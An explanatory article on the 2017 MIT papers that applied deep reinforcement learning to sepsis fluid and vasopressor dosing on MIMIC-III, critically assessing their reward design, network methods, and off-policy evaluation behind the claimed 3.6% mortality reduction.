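# Marzyeh Ghassemi's 2017 work on deep reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment

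## What problem did the 2017 papers take on, and how did they state it for a computer?

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. It is a leading cause of death in intensive care, and doctors disagree about the right doses of two of its main treatments, intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. In 2017 a group whose senior author was Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist then at MIT, tried to learn better doses from old hospital records. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which actions lead to the best results in the long run.

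The first of the group's two papers, *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, set out the method in May 2017. The group published the work at the Machine Learning for Healthcare conference that August, with an estimate that the learned doses could cut hospital mortality by up to 3.6 percentage points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* followed in November, with a different reward and no such estimate. Aniruddh Raghu was first author of both papers. His co-authors were Ghassemi, Leo Celi and Peter Szolovits of MIT, and Matthieu Komorowski, a doctor at Imperial College London. Imran Ahmed of Cambridge joined them for the second.

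### Why the doses were in dispute

Komorowski's later doctoral thesis on the same problem, *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis* (2019), has the fullest account of the medicine. Komorowski explains that the immune system reacts to the infection by releasing large amounts of inflammatory substances. Blood vessels widen and their walls leak, so some fluid escapes into the tissues and the remaining blood is too little to fill the widened vessels. Roughly speaking, fluids treat the loss of volume, and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels and so raise blood pressure, treat the widening.

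Neither treatment stops the leak. Only about 200 mL of a litre of salt solution ends up as extra plasma, and the rest can worsen swelling and reduce blood flow to organs. Too little fluid is also dangerous, and the right amount changes as the illness develops.

For years the standard was an aggressive protocol, early goal-directed therapy, which gave large volumes of fluid quickly. International guidelines continued to recommend 30 mL per kilogram in the first three hours for patients with signs of low blood volume, or about 2.1 litres for someone weighing 70 kg. Then three large randomised trials (ProCESS, ARISE and ProMISe) cast doubt on the protocol, and Komorowski writes that they left doctors with little guidance on what to do instead. Observational studies had linked a large fluid surplus to kidney injury and death, but sicker patients also tend to get more fluid, so the link alone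 doesn't show that the fluid caused the harm. Some doctors favoured starting vasopressors earlier, and nobody knew what blood pressure to aim for in a given patient.

Doctors treated similar patients differently. That is bad for patients but useful for learning from their records, because if every doctor had given the same dose, there would be no evidence of how patients fared on other doses.

### The 2016 model

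Komorowski had made a first attempt in December 2016, in a workshop paper with Anthony Gordon, Celi and Aldo Faisal. Their model sorted patients' conditions into discrete groups and treated everyone in a group as having the same condition. Because the numbers of groups and doses are finite, the problem fits in a table with a row for each group and a column for each dose, and the computer fills in how good each dose is for each group.

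Raghu and colleagues rebuilt a similar model in May as a baseline, with 1,250 groups. They kept its reward, which depended only on whether the patient lived, and its method for estimating how well the doctors were doing. Their main change was to drop the groups and feed each patient's measurements directly into a neural network, so two patients who would have been in the same group could get different advice. The 2016 model had counted deaths within 90 days, but they counted deaths in hospital because too many things missing from the records can affect survival over three months.

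### One patient, four windows

The papers divide each patient's record into four-hour windows. A hypothetical woman with pneumonia whose record covers 16 hours would have four windows.

Her *state* in each window is the list of her measurements. Two are especially important here: the SOFA score, which measures organ failure and is higher in sicker patients, and lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues are short of oxygen. She starts with a SOFA score of 6 and a lactate of 2.0. The *action* is what the doctors give her in that window, such as a fair amount of fluid and no vasopressor. In the second window she is worse, with a SOFA score of 8 and a lactate of 3.0, and the doctors add a vasopressor. By the fourth window her SOFA score has fallen to 5 and her lactate to 1.5, the doctors give neither fluid nor a vasopressor, and she goes on to survive.

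A *policy* is a rule that says which treatment to give in each state. The doctors' habits, taken together, make up the clinicians' policy, and the aim is to find a better one. To define "better", the computer needs a *reward*, a number attached to each window. The *return* from a given window is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the stay, with later ones discounted:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄

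Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the only reward is +15 for survival in the fourth window and γ is 0.99, the return from the first window is 0.99³ × 15, or 14.55. If γ were 0.9, it would be 10.94. Komorowski chose 0.99 for his thesis model because he considered a later death as bad as an immediate one.

The return describes what happened to one patient. A *Q-value* is an expectation: the return to expect after giving treatment *a* in state *s*. It depends on what the doctors do afterwards, so there are different versions of it. One assumes that they carry on with their usual policy. Another, written Q*, assumes the best possible choice in every later window, and it obeys the Bellman equation:

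Q*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × (the highest Q* available in the next state) ]

This equation lets a treatment in the first window get credit for a survival recorded in the fourth, because the value of each later window feeds into the value of the one before it. Once the computer has good estimates of Q*, the policy is to pick the treatment with the highest value in each state.

This set-up, called a Markov decision process, assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. For a patient, that can only be approximately true. Komorowski compares using the available data to "looking through the keyhole of physiology".

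### Why reinforcement learning, and what "offline" costs

Most earlier machine learning in medicine was supervised. A model learns from examples labelled with the right answer and is trained to reproduce the labels. That works for diagnosis, but the only label in the records for a sepsis dose is the dose the doctor chose, so a model trained on it would learn to copy the doctor. Raghu and colleagues preferred reinforcement learning because there was no agreement in the medical literature on what good treatment was, and so no right answer to copy. They also argued that the method suits problems where the result arrives late, after a chain of decisions, and that it can find a good strategy from examples that are far from ideal.

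That last claim is true in principle, but if no doctor ever gave a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, the records contain no evidence of what that dose would do for such patients.

Reinforcement learning normally gets around this by trial and error. A program learning an Atari game can play for millions of hours and try absurd moves. Nobody can let a program do that with septic patients, and Komorowski notes that medicine has no simulator accurate enough to replace them. The 2017 papers therefore used offline learning, in which the computer learned from existing records and never tried anything on a new patient. Raghu and colleagues acknowledged that this limits exploration and makes the optimal policy hard to learn.

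Such data have large gaps. The model in Komorowski's thesis, built on the same database, had 18,800 possible pairings of patient group and dose, and 13,626 of them never occurred in the training records. A network of the kind used in 2017 still produces a Q-value for every possible dose in every state, including doses that doctors hardly ever gave to such patients.

### The patients and their measurements

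The records came from MIMIC-III, a de-identified research database. According to MIT, it covers over forty thousand patients who stayed in the critical care units of one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, between 2001 and 2012.

The team identified patients with sepsis using the Sepsis-3 criteria, which Singer, Deutschman and colleagues set out in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (2016). A database doesn't record when sepsis began, so the team had to infer it. They counted an infection as suspected if doctors had both prescribed antibiotics and sent body fluids for culture. If the culture came first, the antibiotics had to follow within 72 hours; if the antibiotics came first, the culture had to follow within 24 hours. The team took the earlier event as the onset. The patient also needed a SOFA score of at least 2. The team assumed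 that everyone had started from zero, so long-standing organ trouble could count towards the 2 points.

They left out patients who received no intravenous fluid and those with eight or more variables missing. This left 17,898 patients, of whom 15,583 survived and 2,315 (12.9%) died in hospital. Those who died were older, with an average age of 69.9 years compared with 63.4 for survivors.

Each patient's data run from up to 24 hours before onset to 48 hours after it, divided into at most 18 windows. When a window held several readings of the same measurement, the team took their mean or sum. The May paper used 47 measurements per window, including age, blood pressure, heart rate, kidney and liver tests, urine and other fluid output, and whether the patient was on a ventilator. The November paper added the window's number, for a total of 48. Neither list includes the doses given in earlier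 windows, although a patient whose blood pressure is normal because of a vasopressor is in a very different condition from one whose blood pressure is normal without it.

### The 25 actions

In each window the computer chose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, so there were 25 combinations. Level 0 meant none. Levels 1 to 4 were the quartiles of the doses that doctors had actually given, leaving out the zeros. For fluid the team used the total volume over the four hours, adjusted for how concentrated the fluid was, and for vasopressors the highest dose in the window. Komorowski gives the ranges for the same five-level scheme in his later model:

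| Level | Fluid in four hours, mL (median) | Share of windows | Vasopressor, µg/kg/min (median) | Share of windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 23.3% | none | 83.1% |
| 1 | up to 50 (30) | 18.5% | up to 0.08 (0.04) | 4.1% |
| 2 | 50–180 (85) | 19.8% | 0.08–0.22 (0.13) | 4.4% |
| 3 | 180–530 (320) | 19.2% | 0.22–0.45 (0.27) | 3.9% |
| 4 | over 530 (946) | 19.2% | over 0.45 (0.68) | 4.5% |

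The top fluid level is so broad that 600 mL and three litres count as the same treatment, and the argument over early resuscitation was largely about volumes in that range. Doctors gave no vasopressors in five windows out of six, so the evidence about any particular vasopressor dose comes from a small part of the data.

In *Representation and Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Glycemic Control in Septic Patients* (2017), Weng, Gao and colleagues, including Szolovits, had the computer choose a target blood glucose level and left the drugs and doses to the doctor. One advantage, they wrote, was that errors in the recorded timing of doses no longer mattered. The sepsis team instead used doses as the actions, which makes the advice more direct but leaves the model exposed to such errors.

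### Two ways of keeping score

The reward in the May paper is +15 in the last window if the patient survived, −15 if not, and 0 in every other window. It measures what patients care about, but it does not show which of up to 18 decisions helped. Raghu and colleagues named this as a weakness and suggested a reward with more clinical information.

The November paper put one in. Raghu and colleagues kept the ±15 at the end and gave every earlier window a small reward that depends on how the patient changed by the next one:

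r = −0.025 × [1 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0, otherwise 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The tanh function flattens large numbers, so this term stays between -2 and 2 however much lactate changes. The team wanted to keep the small rewards from outweighing the final one.

In the first window of the invented patient, SOFA goes from 6 to 8 and lactate rises by 1. The SOFA term is −0.125 × 2 = −0.25. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the lactate term is −1.52, and the reward is −1.77. Her whole stay looks like this:

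| Window | SOFA | Lactate | Fluid level, vasopressor level | May reward | November reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.0 | 3, 0 | 0 | −1.77 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.0 | 3, 2 | 0 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.5 | 1, 1 | 0 | +1.90 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.5 | 0, 0 | +15 | +15 |

Lactate far outweighs SOFA in the reward. A 1-point rise in lactate lowers the reward about as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA, which would be a catastrophic decline. The team described the reward as penalising high SOFA scores, but the term that does so is tiny, applies only when the score stays the same, and is the same size at a score of 20 as at 1. Because the lactate term flattens out for large changes, a patient's lactate can climb by 1 in each of four windows, then drop by 4 in a single window, and the lactate terms will add up to about −4.1 before discounting even though it is back where it started. Over a long stay, such totals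 are not negligible next to 15.

There is also a medical objection. Komorowski, a co-author of the paper, decided in his thesis against intermediate rewards, including one for clearing lactate, because nobody knows the right targets for an individual patient. He cites trials in which treatments improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term but failed to improve survival or even made it worse. A computer rewarded for lowering lactate may likewise learn to lower it without improving survival.

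Both papers share a problem with the final reward of ±15. The data stop 48 hours after onset, but the reward depends on whether the patient dies at any time in hospital, so the last recorded treatment can be penalized for a death that came many days later. Komorowski found the opposite error in his later model. Some patients were still severely ill when their data ended but went on to survive, and the model rated their final dose highly even though it probably had little to do with their survival.

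## What did the networks learn, and where did the 3.6% figure come from?

Raghu and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate Q*, the return to expect from a treatment if the best treatment follows in every later window. They had no correct Q-values to train it on, so they used the doctors' records, split into single steps. Each step contained a patient's state, the treatment, the reward that followed, and the state four hours later.

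### How the network learns

The network takes the patient's 47 or 48 measurements, passes them through two hidden layers of 128 units each, and outputs 25 Q-values, one for each combination of fluid and vasopressor doses.

At first the outputs are meaningless. For each recorded step, the computer works out a target, meaning a better guess at the Q-value in the light of what happened next. It then adjusts the network's weights so that the output for the treatment the doctor gave moves towards the target. Raghu and colleagues give the target in November as:

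target = r + γ × Q(s′, a*; θ′), where a* is the treatment with the highest Q(s′, a; θ)

Here s′ is the next state, θ is the weights of the main network, and θ′ is the weights of a copy that lags behind it. (The May paper prints s instead of s′, which looks like a slip.) This is the Bellman equation with the network's own estimates in place of the unknown Q*. The lagging copy is meant to keep training stable, because without it every adjustment to the main network would also move the target that network is trained to match.

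In her second window, the invented patient received fluid level 3 and vasopressor level 2, and the November reward was 0.90. If the main network gives its highest Q-value for her next state to fluid level 1 with no vasopressor, and the copy gives that treatment a Q-value of 8, the target with γ at 0.99 is 0.90 + 0.99 × 8, or 8.82. If the main network's current output for the second window is 7, it is 1.82 below the target, and the computer shifts the weights a little to raise it.

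Her doctors actually gave level 1 of both drugs in that next window, but the target doesn't depend on what they gave, which is how the network can learn a policy different from theirs. This is also a weakness, because the 8 may be a guess about a treatment that hardly any such patient received.

The November team repeated this for 80,000 batches of 32 steps. They trained on 80% of the patients, who had at most about 258,000 windows in total, so each window was used at least about ten times on average. They capped the copy's Q-values at ±20 and penalised the main network for exceeding that range. In May the limit was ±15, the largest return possible under that reward.

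### Overestimated Q-values

The highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Suppose all 25 treatments are equally good for some patient, and the network's errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that the estimates are right on average. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) show that with m actions, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.92 for 25 treatments. That excess enters the target for the previous window, and from there the targets for earlier windows. It can change which treatment ranks highest because it differs between states and treatments. If it were the same everywhere, it would do no harm.

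In their remedy, shown in the formula above, the main network chooses the treatment and the copy supplies its value. If one network overrates a treatment by chance, the other may not. On six Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues found that the ordinary method's estimates ended up well above the returns the program achieved, while the double version's were much closer.

The double network only partly corrects the problem, although Raghu and colleagues wrote that it solves it. The copy is an earlier version of the same network and shares many of its errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as partial. The sepsis networks also learned from a fixed set of records, so they could not try an overrated dose and see the result, as the Atari program could with an overrated move. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, a later study with nearly the same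 design as the November one, adds a penalty of a kind commonly used to keep a learned policy close to the recorded one.

### Two more changes to the network

A patient about to leave intensive care will probably survive on almost any reasonable dose. The team wanted to separate how well the patient was doing from how good the treatment was, and for this they used a design from Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The network splits into two streams after its shared layers. One estimates V, the value of the state, and the other estimates A, the advantage of each treatment. The network then combines them:

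Q(s, a) = V(s) + [A(s, a) − the average of A over all 25 treatments]

Without the subtraction, adding 5 to V and taking 5 off every advantage would leave the Q-values unchanged, so V and the advantages would have no definite meaning.

With the split, every recorded step helps to estimate V, whichever treatment the patient got. Wang and colleagues tested this in a simple maze where they could calculate the true Q-values. The split network learned about as fast as an ordinary one with five actions, and did better when they added actions that did nothing, for a total of 10 or 20. Dosing may be similar, since neighbouring levels of a drug often have much the same effect. But the split can't show that a treatment caused an outcome. If doctors give high doses to patients who are sicker in ways the measurements miss, the high doses will still look bad.

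The team also changed how often the network trains on each step. Because the May reward comes only in the last window and its effect spreads back one window at a time, the network learns nothing from most steps at first. The team therefore used prioritised replay, from *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), which returns more often to the steps where the network's output was furthest from its target. This speeds up learning, but more training can't reduce every large error. A death that nobody could have predicted keeps producing a large error however often the network trains on it.

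### Compressing the patient's state

In May, Raghu and colleagues trained two versions of the network. The plain version took the measurements directly, while the other took a compressed version of them from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. If the hidden layer holds enough information to rebuild the measurements, its values can be used in their place. "Sparse" means that training also penalises the hidden units when their activity departs from a chosen target, usually a low one, so that only a few respond strongly to any one patient. The researchers hoped the treatment network would learn more easily from this compressed version.

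The team plotted deaths against the two main directions of variation in the compressed states and found a clear gradient, which they suggested might explain why this version did well. The gradient shows that the compressed state carries information about who will die, but choosing a dose requires information about who would do better on a different dose.

### What the policies recommended

To compare the policies, the team counted how often the doctors and each network chose each of the 25 combinations across all the test patients' windows. Doctors mostly gave no vasopressor. The autoencoder network followed this pattern closely and the plain network less so. Raghu and colleagues considered the result sensible because many patients with sepsis do not have low blood pressure, and few controlled trials had shown that vasopressors improve outcomes. It is reassuring that the networks did not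 recommend anything wild, but a network that merely copied the doctors would have produced the same pattern.

Both networks also favoured two combinations: a medium amount of fluid with a fairly high vasopressor dose (levels 2 and 3), and no fluid with an intermediate vasopressor dose (levels 0 and 2). The second looks odd because doctors usually give fluids first and add a vasopressor if the blood pressure stays low. It could still be reasonable late in a stay, for a patient who has already had several litres. The counts pool early and late windows, so they don't show whether the networks chose it mainly for such patients.

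For the same reason, the counts give little support to the paper's conclusion that the policies had learned that vasopressors "may not be favored as a first response to sepsis". That conclusion is about the order of treatments, which the counts don't show. Raghu and colleagues also pointed out that the networks' intermediate fluid doses agreed with a recent study linking large volumes on the first day to a higher risk of death. That study analyzed a national database, so its result too could reflect doctors giving more fluid to sicker patients.

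### From returns to deaths

The networks were trained to raise the return, and a return of 10.73 means nothing to a doctor. To turn returns into death rates, the team first needed Q-values for the clinicians' policy. They went back to the table of 1,250 patient groups and filled it in with a method called SARSA:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of each adjustment, and a′ is the treatment the doctor gave in the next window. Because the method doesn't search for a better treatment, it estimates how patients fare when doctors treat them as usual.

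The team then looked up the Q-value for each window of the 3,580 test patients and sorted the windows into bins by Q-value. They marked each window 1 if the patient died in hospital and 0 if not, so the average in each bin was its mortality. The resulting curve showed mortality falling as Q-values rose, apart from some irregularity at the lowest Q-values, where there were few examples.

As a check, they used the curve to estimate mortality at the doctors' average return and got 13.9%. Actual mortality was 13.7% among the test patients, slightly above the 12.9% for the whole cohort. The check is weaker than it looks because they derived the curve from the deaths of those same test patients.

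Next they estimated the return of each learned policy with a doubly robust estimator, which combines the recorded outcomes with a model's predictions, and read the mortality off the curve:

| Policy | Expected return | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 9.87 | 13.9 ± 0.5% |
| Plain network | 10.16 | 12.8 ± 0.5% |
| Autoencoder network | 10.73 | 11.2 ± 0.4% |

The gap between the clinicians and the autoencoder network is 2.7 percentage points, or 27 fewer deaths per thousand patients. The paper gives the possible reduction as 1.8 to 3.6 points, and in one place as "up to 4%". It doesn't explain the range, but the error ranges in the table reproduce it exactly. Subtracting the network's highest figure from the clinicians' lowest gives 13.4 − 11.6 = 1.8, and subtracting the network's lowest from the clinicians' highest gives 14.4 − 10.8 = 3.6. This derivation is a reconstruction,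 but it is consistent with the conference abstract, in which Raghu and colleagues call the 3.6% a reduction in "absolute" mortality.

If the reconstruction is right, 3.6% is the most favourable end of the range and holds only if the mortality estimate for the doctors is too low and the one for the network is too high. Treating the two errors as independent would give a difference of about 2.7 ± 0.6 percentage points.

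The conversion from return to mortality roughly matches simple arithmetic. With +15 for a survival and −15 for a death, and ignoring discounting, one extra survivor in every hundred patients raises the average return by 0.3. The rise from 9.87 to 10.73 should then lower mortality by about 2.9 percentage points, close to the 2.7 in the table. The main concern is therefore the accuracy of the 10.73, for which the table gives no error range. If the true return were 9.87, only 0.86 lower, the whole benefit would vanish.

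*Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, 2019) gives some idea of how large the error might be. It compared several methods on the same problem using the November reward, estimated returns on repeated samples of 200 patients, and reported how much they varied. On one estimator the doctors scored 9.82 ± 0.67, a network using the raw measurements 9.83 ± 2.30, and a network using an autoencoder 11.0 ± 2.0. This autoencoder was a different type that also took in the patient's earlier windows. The order is the same as in 2017, but the networks' spreads are more than twice the 0.86 gap between the autoencoder network and the doctors in May. Samples of 200 vary more than the full test set would, so these spreads don't apply directly to the 2017 results. Still, Raghu wrote that it was hard to say that any of the methods improved on the doctors.

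The team's main change in 2017 was to replace the table of patient groups with a neural network. But in his comparison, a table built from the current window and the three before it scored 11.35 ± 1.56, at least as well as the networks.

The choice of reward can matter just as much. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* converts returns into mortality in a similar way, and its mortality estimates for policies trained on different rewards range from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for clinicians.

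### Distance from the recommended dose

Raghu and colleagues also checked the policy directly against recorded deaths. For every window in the test set, they calculated the difference between the dose the policy recommended and the dose the doctor gave. They grouped windows with similar differences and calculated what share of each group belonged to patients who died. They reasoned that if the policy is good, mortality should be lowest where the difference is zero and rise on either side.

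The team judged that both networks had learned something useful about vasopressors. In the autoencoder network's plot, mortality rose sharply where the recommended dose was far above the one given, but there were few such cases. For fluids, the plain network's plot had the expected dip in mortality where the two doses matched. In the autoencoder network's plot, mortality kept falling as the difference between the doses increased, and the team called that network's fluid policy weaker.

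The two checks disagree. The policy with the lowest estimated mortality, which produced the 3.6% figure, did worse on fluids than the policy it was supposed to improve on. The plots can't reliably settle the disagreement either, because sicker patients tend to receive doses that differ from the recommended ones and are also more likely to die.

### The November results

In the November paper, Raghu and colleagues dropped the autoencoder and fed the 48 measurements directly into the network. They split the results by how ill the patient was in each window, using SOFA scores under 5, from 5 to 15, and over 15. The invented patient, whose score ranged from 5 to 8, would be in the middle band throughout.

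In the low and middle bands, doctors rarely gave vasopressors and the network rarely chose them. In the high band, doctors used them much more, and the network's choices no longer resembled theirs. The team thought this was probably because the network had very few high-band windows to learn from.

The team repeated the dose-difference check for the middle and high bands. They left out the low band because few of those patients died and mortality hardly changed with the dose. In the middle band, mortality was lowest where doctor and network agreed, which the team took as a sign of the policy's "potential validity". This was not true in the high band, and they advised that it might not be wise to rely on the model for patients with high SOFA scores. The favourable evidence therefore comes entirely from the middle band, which is very broad. A patient with a score of 5 is in much less danger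 than one with a score of 15, so doctors will treat them differently.

Splitting the results this way was an improvement on the May paper, where a single plot for all patients could have hidden the failure among the sickest. That failure makes the policy less useful, since a doctor might most want a second opinion on these patients.

The paper contains no estimate of mortality, although its introduction lists policies that "could improve patient outcomes and reduce patient mortality" among its contributions. The team applied the doubly robust estimator again, and in their initial results the learned policy scored higher than the clinicians'. But they warned that the estimate might be unreliable, because the policy always picks a single treatment, and when the doctor had chosen a different one, the estimator often had to rely on a model's prediction. The warning also applies to the 3.6% figure,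 because the team used the same estimator to evaluate the May policies, which also picked a single treatment in every state.

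## Can old records show that such a policy is better than doctors?

Nobody treated a patient according to the 2017 policies, so the team had to estimate how patients would have fared under them from records of patients treated by doctors. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. The natural approach is to find patients whose treatment happened to match the policy's recommendations and see how many survived. Importance weighting is a formal version of this idea.

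### Importance weights

An importance weight measures how much more or less likely a patient's recorded course of treatment would be under the new policy than under the clinicians' policy. For each window, the computer divides the probability that the new policy picks the recorded treatment by the probability that doctors pick it. It then multiplies the results together:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / μ(a₂|s₂)] × …

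Here π(a|s) is the new policy's probability of giving treatment *a* in state *s*, and μ(a|s) is the doctors' probability of giving it. The new policy's estimated value is the average of the weight times the return over all patients.

For example, a patient might have three windows, and in each one doctors might give the treatment she received to half of the patients in her state. The 2017 policies were deterministic, meaning that they always picked the same treatment in a given state, so π is 1 if the policy picks the treatment she received and 0 if it doesn't. If the policy agrees with her doctor in all three windows, her weight is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Doctors would give this course of treatment to only one such patient in eight, so she stands in for all eight. If the policy chooses differently in the second window, her weight is 2 × 0 × 2 = 0, and her record doesn't count even though the policy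 agreed with her doctor twice.

Long stays make full agreement very unlikely. If the policy and the doctor agree 80% of the time, independently in each window, they will agree throughout a 13-window stay for about 5% of patients. If they agree half the time, the share falls to one patient in 8,192.

### What the doubly robust estimator adds

The estimator that the team used in 2017 combines these weights with a model that predicts returns. In their November appendix, Raghu and colleagues give it as a recursion, which in slightly simpler notation is:

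V(t) = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × [r_t + γ × V(t+1) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

V̂ is the model's prediction of the return under the new policy, Q̂ is its prediction if the patient first gets the recorded treatment, and ρ is the probability ratio for one window. The part in brackets is the model's error. The calculation starts in the last window and works backwards, using what happened to correct the prediction. The estimator is called "doubly robust" because it is correct on average if either the model or the probabilities are correct.

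Suppose the model predicts returns of 11, 12 and 13 for the same patient in her three windows. The reward is the May one, +15 for survival and −15 for death, and to keep things simple there is no discounting. Where policy and doctor agree, ρ is 2 and Q̂ equals V̂. If they agree throughout and she survives, the third window gives 13 + 2 × (15 − 13) = 17, the second gives 12 + 2 × (17 − 12) = 22, and the first gives 11 + 2 × (22 − 11) = 33. Other cases work the same way:

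| Policy and doctor | Estimate if she survives | Estimate if she dies |
|---|---|---|
| Agree in all three windows | 33 | −207 |
| Disagree in the second window | 13 | 13 |
| Disagree in the first window | 11 | 11 |

Once the policy and the doctors disagree on a patient's treatment, whether she lived or died doesn't affect the estimate. If they disagree in the first window, her estimate is just the model's prediction. If they agree throughout, her outcome does count, but the result is far outside the possible range of −15 to 15, and such extremes average out only over a large number of patients.

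Raghu and colleagues gave this as the reason for their November warning that the estimate might be unreliable, and added that they could not easily provide statistical guarantees. In May they had called the estimate "unbiased" and said that the method allowed accurate comparisons. They still used the word "unbiased" in November, which does not strictly contradict the warning, because an unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions of a study but can be far off in any one of them. The estimate is unbiased only if the team knows how often doctors choose each treatment in each state, and if doctors sometimes chose the treatment the policy recommends.

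The May paper is also unclear about which patients were used to evaluate the policies. Raghu and colleagues say in their methods that they used the training patients, but in their results that they used the test patients. If they used the training patients, the estimates probably make the policies look better than they are, because the policies had learned from those same outcomes.

### 25 patients out of 3,855

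In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski and Celi but not Ghassemi, measured how serious these problems are for sepsis. They learned their own policy rather than testing the 2017 networks. They used 750 patient groups and data from 19,275 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with the same four-hour windows and the same kind of 25-treatment grid as the 2017 work. The reward was +100 for surviving 90 days and −100 for dying.

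They randomly split the patients into training and test sets 50 times and tried four estimators. Two of these, including the doubly robust estimator that Raghu's team had used, gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. The 2017 estimates, such as 10.73, were within the possible range, but this is weak reassurance because an estimate that came almost entirely from the model would look reasonable too.

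The other two estimators rescale the weights, which makes the results more realistic but adds some bias. Patients whose weight is zero still don't affect the estimate. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a weight above zero. Gottesman and colleagues call this number the effective sample size. Statisticians often use a stricter measure, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, by which three patients with weights of 8, 1 and 1 count as about 1.5. With 25 equally weighted patients, one more death would raise mortality by 4 percentage points, which is more than the improvement claimed in May.

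The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 windows, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 windows for the whole dataset. A short stay leaves fewer chances for the doctors and the policy to disagree, so the patients who remain in the calculation provide little evidence about patients who need days of treatment.

This can happen even to a policy that stays close to normal practice. The group tested one that always gives the treatment doctors most often give in each state, which is as close to doctors' practice as a deterministic policy can get. That left 167 patients, with stays averaging 6 windows.

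The estimators disagreed about which policy was best. The weighted doubly robust estimator favoured the learned policy, though the ranges were wide. On the weighted estimator that used no model, the learned policy showed no advantage, and the policy of never treating anyone scored best. Only patients who had received neither drug counted towards that policy's score, and they were mostly at low risk. Very sick patients left untreated would in principle get very large weights and balance out the healthier ones, but the records contain hardly any such patients.

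Newer work on the same database has had a similar problem. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared always giving intravenous fluids with never giving them, using an outcome based on SOFA scores for which lower is better. An existing estimator gave 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals. A new estimator, designed for data in which some actions are hidden, gave 62.1 and 68.6, and the intervals did not overlap. So whether the records show a benefit from fluids can depend on the choice of estimator.

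### A model that predicted almost no deaths

If the weights leave so few patients, the result depends heavily on the model. In a footnote, Gottesman and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how far off their model was. They discounted later rewards by 0.95 per window, so over an average stay of 13 windows the final reward shrinks to 0.95¹³, or about 0.51, of its size. Mortality was 21%, so the average final reward under the doctors was 0.79 × 100 − 0.21 × 100 = 58, and the value of the doctors' policy was 0.51 × 58, or about 30. This agrees with the estimate from the data.

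If no patient died, the value would be about 51. The model's estimate for the learned policy was around 50, which corresponds to a mortality of about 1%. A value of 70 would require no deaths and stays roughly half as long, which no choice of fluids and vasopressors will achieve for patients with sepsis.

Estimates of the policy's performance are probably somewhat too high, for the same reason that Q-values tend to be. The 2017 team used a different model, which may have been better, but it also had to predict the results of treatments that the patients did not get.

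### Sicker patients get more treatment

More patients would not solve the next problem. Because sicker patients get higher doses, high doses go together with death even when they help. This is confounding by severity. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, describe a simple case in which all patients are either healthy or sick. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

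| | Died with aggressive treatment | Died without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 360 of 900 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Healthier patients | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| All patients | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

The treatment helps both groups, but a computer that couldn't tell them apart would conclude that it more than doubles the risk of death.

The 2017 networks could largely tell sicker patients from less sick ones, because their inputs included the SOFA score, lactate and blood pressure. But doctors may have known things that the inputs left out, and Raghu and colleagues acknowledged in November that missing factors could confound the results. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can establish that a dataset contains all the confounders, so researchers have to use medical knowledge to judge whether anything important is missing.

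When doctors judge that a patient can't be saved, they may stop vasopressors and keep the patient comfortable. In the data, the vasopressor stops and the patient dies soon afterwards, which makes stopping look deadly. Komorowski's later sepsis study excluded patients who seemed to fit this pattern, but the 2017 papers list no such exclusion.

Severity of illness can also lead a policy to recommend too little treatment. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained no comparable untreated patients, so the algorithm had bad results for the usual treatment and none for the alternative, and it selected the alternative. A doctor would see this mistake at once, but an estimator can't detect it without data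 on untreated patients.

### Why the dose-difference plots don't help

Raghu's team also used dose-difference plots as evidence. A U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero counted in a policy's favour.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plots for their own policy and got the same favorable-looking U-shaped curve. They then plotted a policy that picks treatments at random and one that never treats anyone. Both produced similar curves, and for vasopressors the curves for all three policies were indistinguishable.

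The no-treatment policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the gap is the dose the doctor gave, and the curve shows that patients on higher doses die more often. The learned policy produces a similar curve because of how the team divided the doses into levels. The typical fluid doses at levels 1 and 2 are tiny compared with those at level 4, so on an axis long enough to show the largest doses, recommending one of these small doses looks almost the same as recommending nothing. Unless a policy picks the top level, its curve will resemble the no-treatment curve.

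This takes away most of the support for the November policy, whose best result was a plot of this kind for patients with mid-range SOFA scores. Restricting the plot to one severity band reduces the confounding, but that band was too broad to remove it.

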